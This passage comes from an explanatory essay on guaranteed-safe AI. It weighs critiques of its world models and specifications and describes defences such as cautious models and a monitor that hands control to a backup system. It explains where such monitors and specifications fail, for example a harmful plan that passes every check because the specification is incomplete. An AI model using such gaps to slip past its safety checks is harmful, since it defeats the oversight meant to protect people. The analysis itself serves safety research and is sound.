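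A designer could respond to this risk by using every defence at once. If three defences each independently reject 90 per cent of bad plans and 30 per cent of good ones, only one bad plan in a thousand gets through, but only about a third of the good plans survive. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because defences that all rely on the same world model will tend to miss the same mistakes.

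### Which component is harder to get right

Knowing which component is more likely to be wrong would help engineers decide where to put their effort before anything has failed. Critics of guaranteed-safe AI have attacked both components. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes an essay by Andrew Dickson, who argues that the proofs will apply only to simplified representations of the world. His example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed but none that the craft would land safely. The response also quotes the computer scientist Tom Dietterich as saying that "Safety in an open world cannot be proved" because nobody can measure their own uncertainty perfectly.

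Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system can pose a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it can, accurate enough world models must be possible. This shows that some system could predict the world well, but not that engineers would have a model they can read and check. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that making a model accurate may conflict with making it readable and checkable.

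*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* makes a stronger case by arguing that the model can be cautious instead of precise. For example, a designer could guarantee that a virus can't infect people without simulating a human body. They could check each protein of the virus against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This would also rule out some helpful gene therapies. The designer could also add a monitor that compares observations with predictions and hands control to a simpler backup system when they differ. The advanced system then needs to prove only that the backup could still recover, which may mean looking just two steps ahead. If each step has a 0.1 per cent chance of error, a two-step check is at least 99.8 per cent likely to be free of error, compared with 37 per cent for a plan of 1,000 steps. Later checks can still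 introduce new errors, but each one starts from fresh observations.

The response defends specifications in a similar way. Designers don't have to write down everything people value if they can describe a set of states that is safe to enter and forbid the rest. AI systems could search for gaps in a draft specification by generating surprising cases that it permits. But the response concedes that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots, because language is so open that formally specifying safety seems intractable. It also concedes that the approach is less suited to problems that depend on what particular individuals do, which is mainly a difficulty for the world model.

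Specifications seem harder to trust than the other components, even when they are short and easy to write, because a cautious model and a monitor both protect only against wrong predictions. A virus that destroys wheat could pass every safety test if the tests only check whether it can enter human cells. Each prediction about those cells would be correct, so nothing would trigger the monitor to hand over control.
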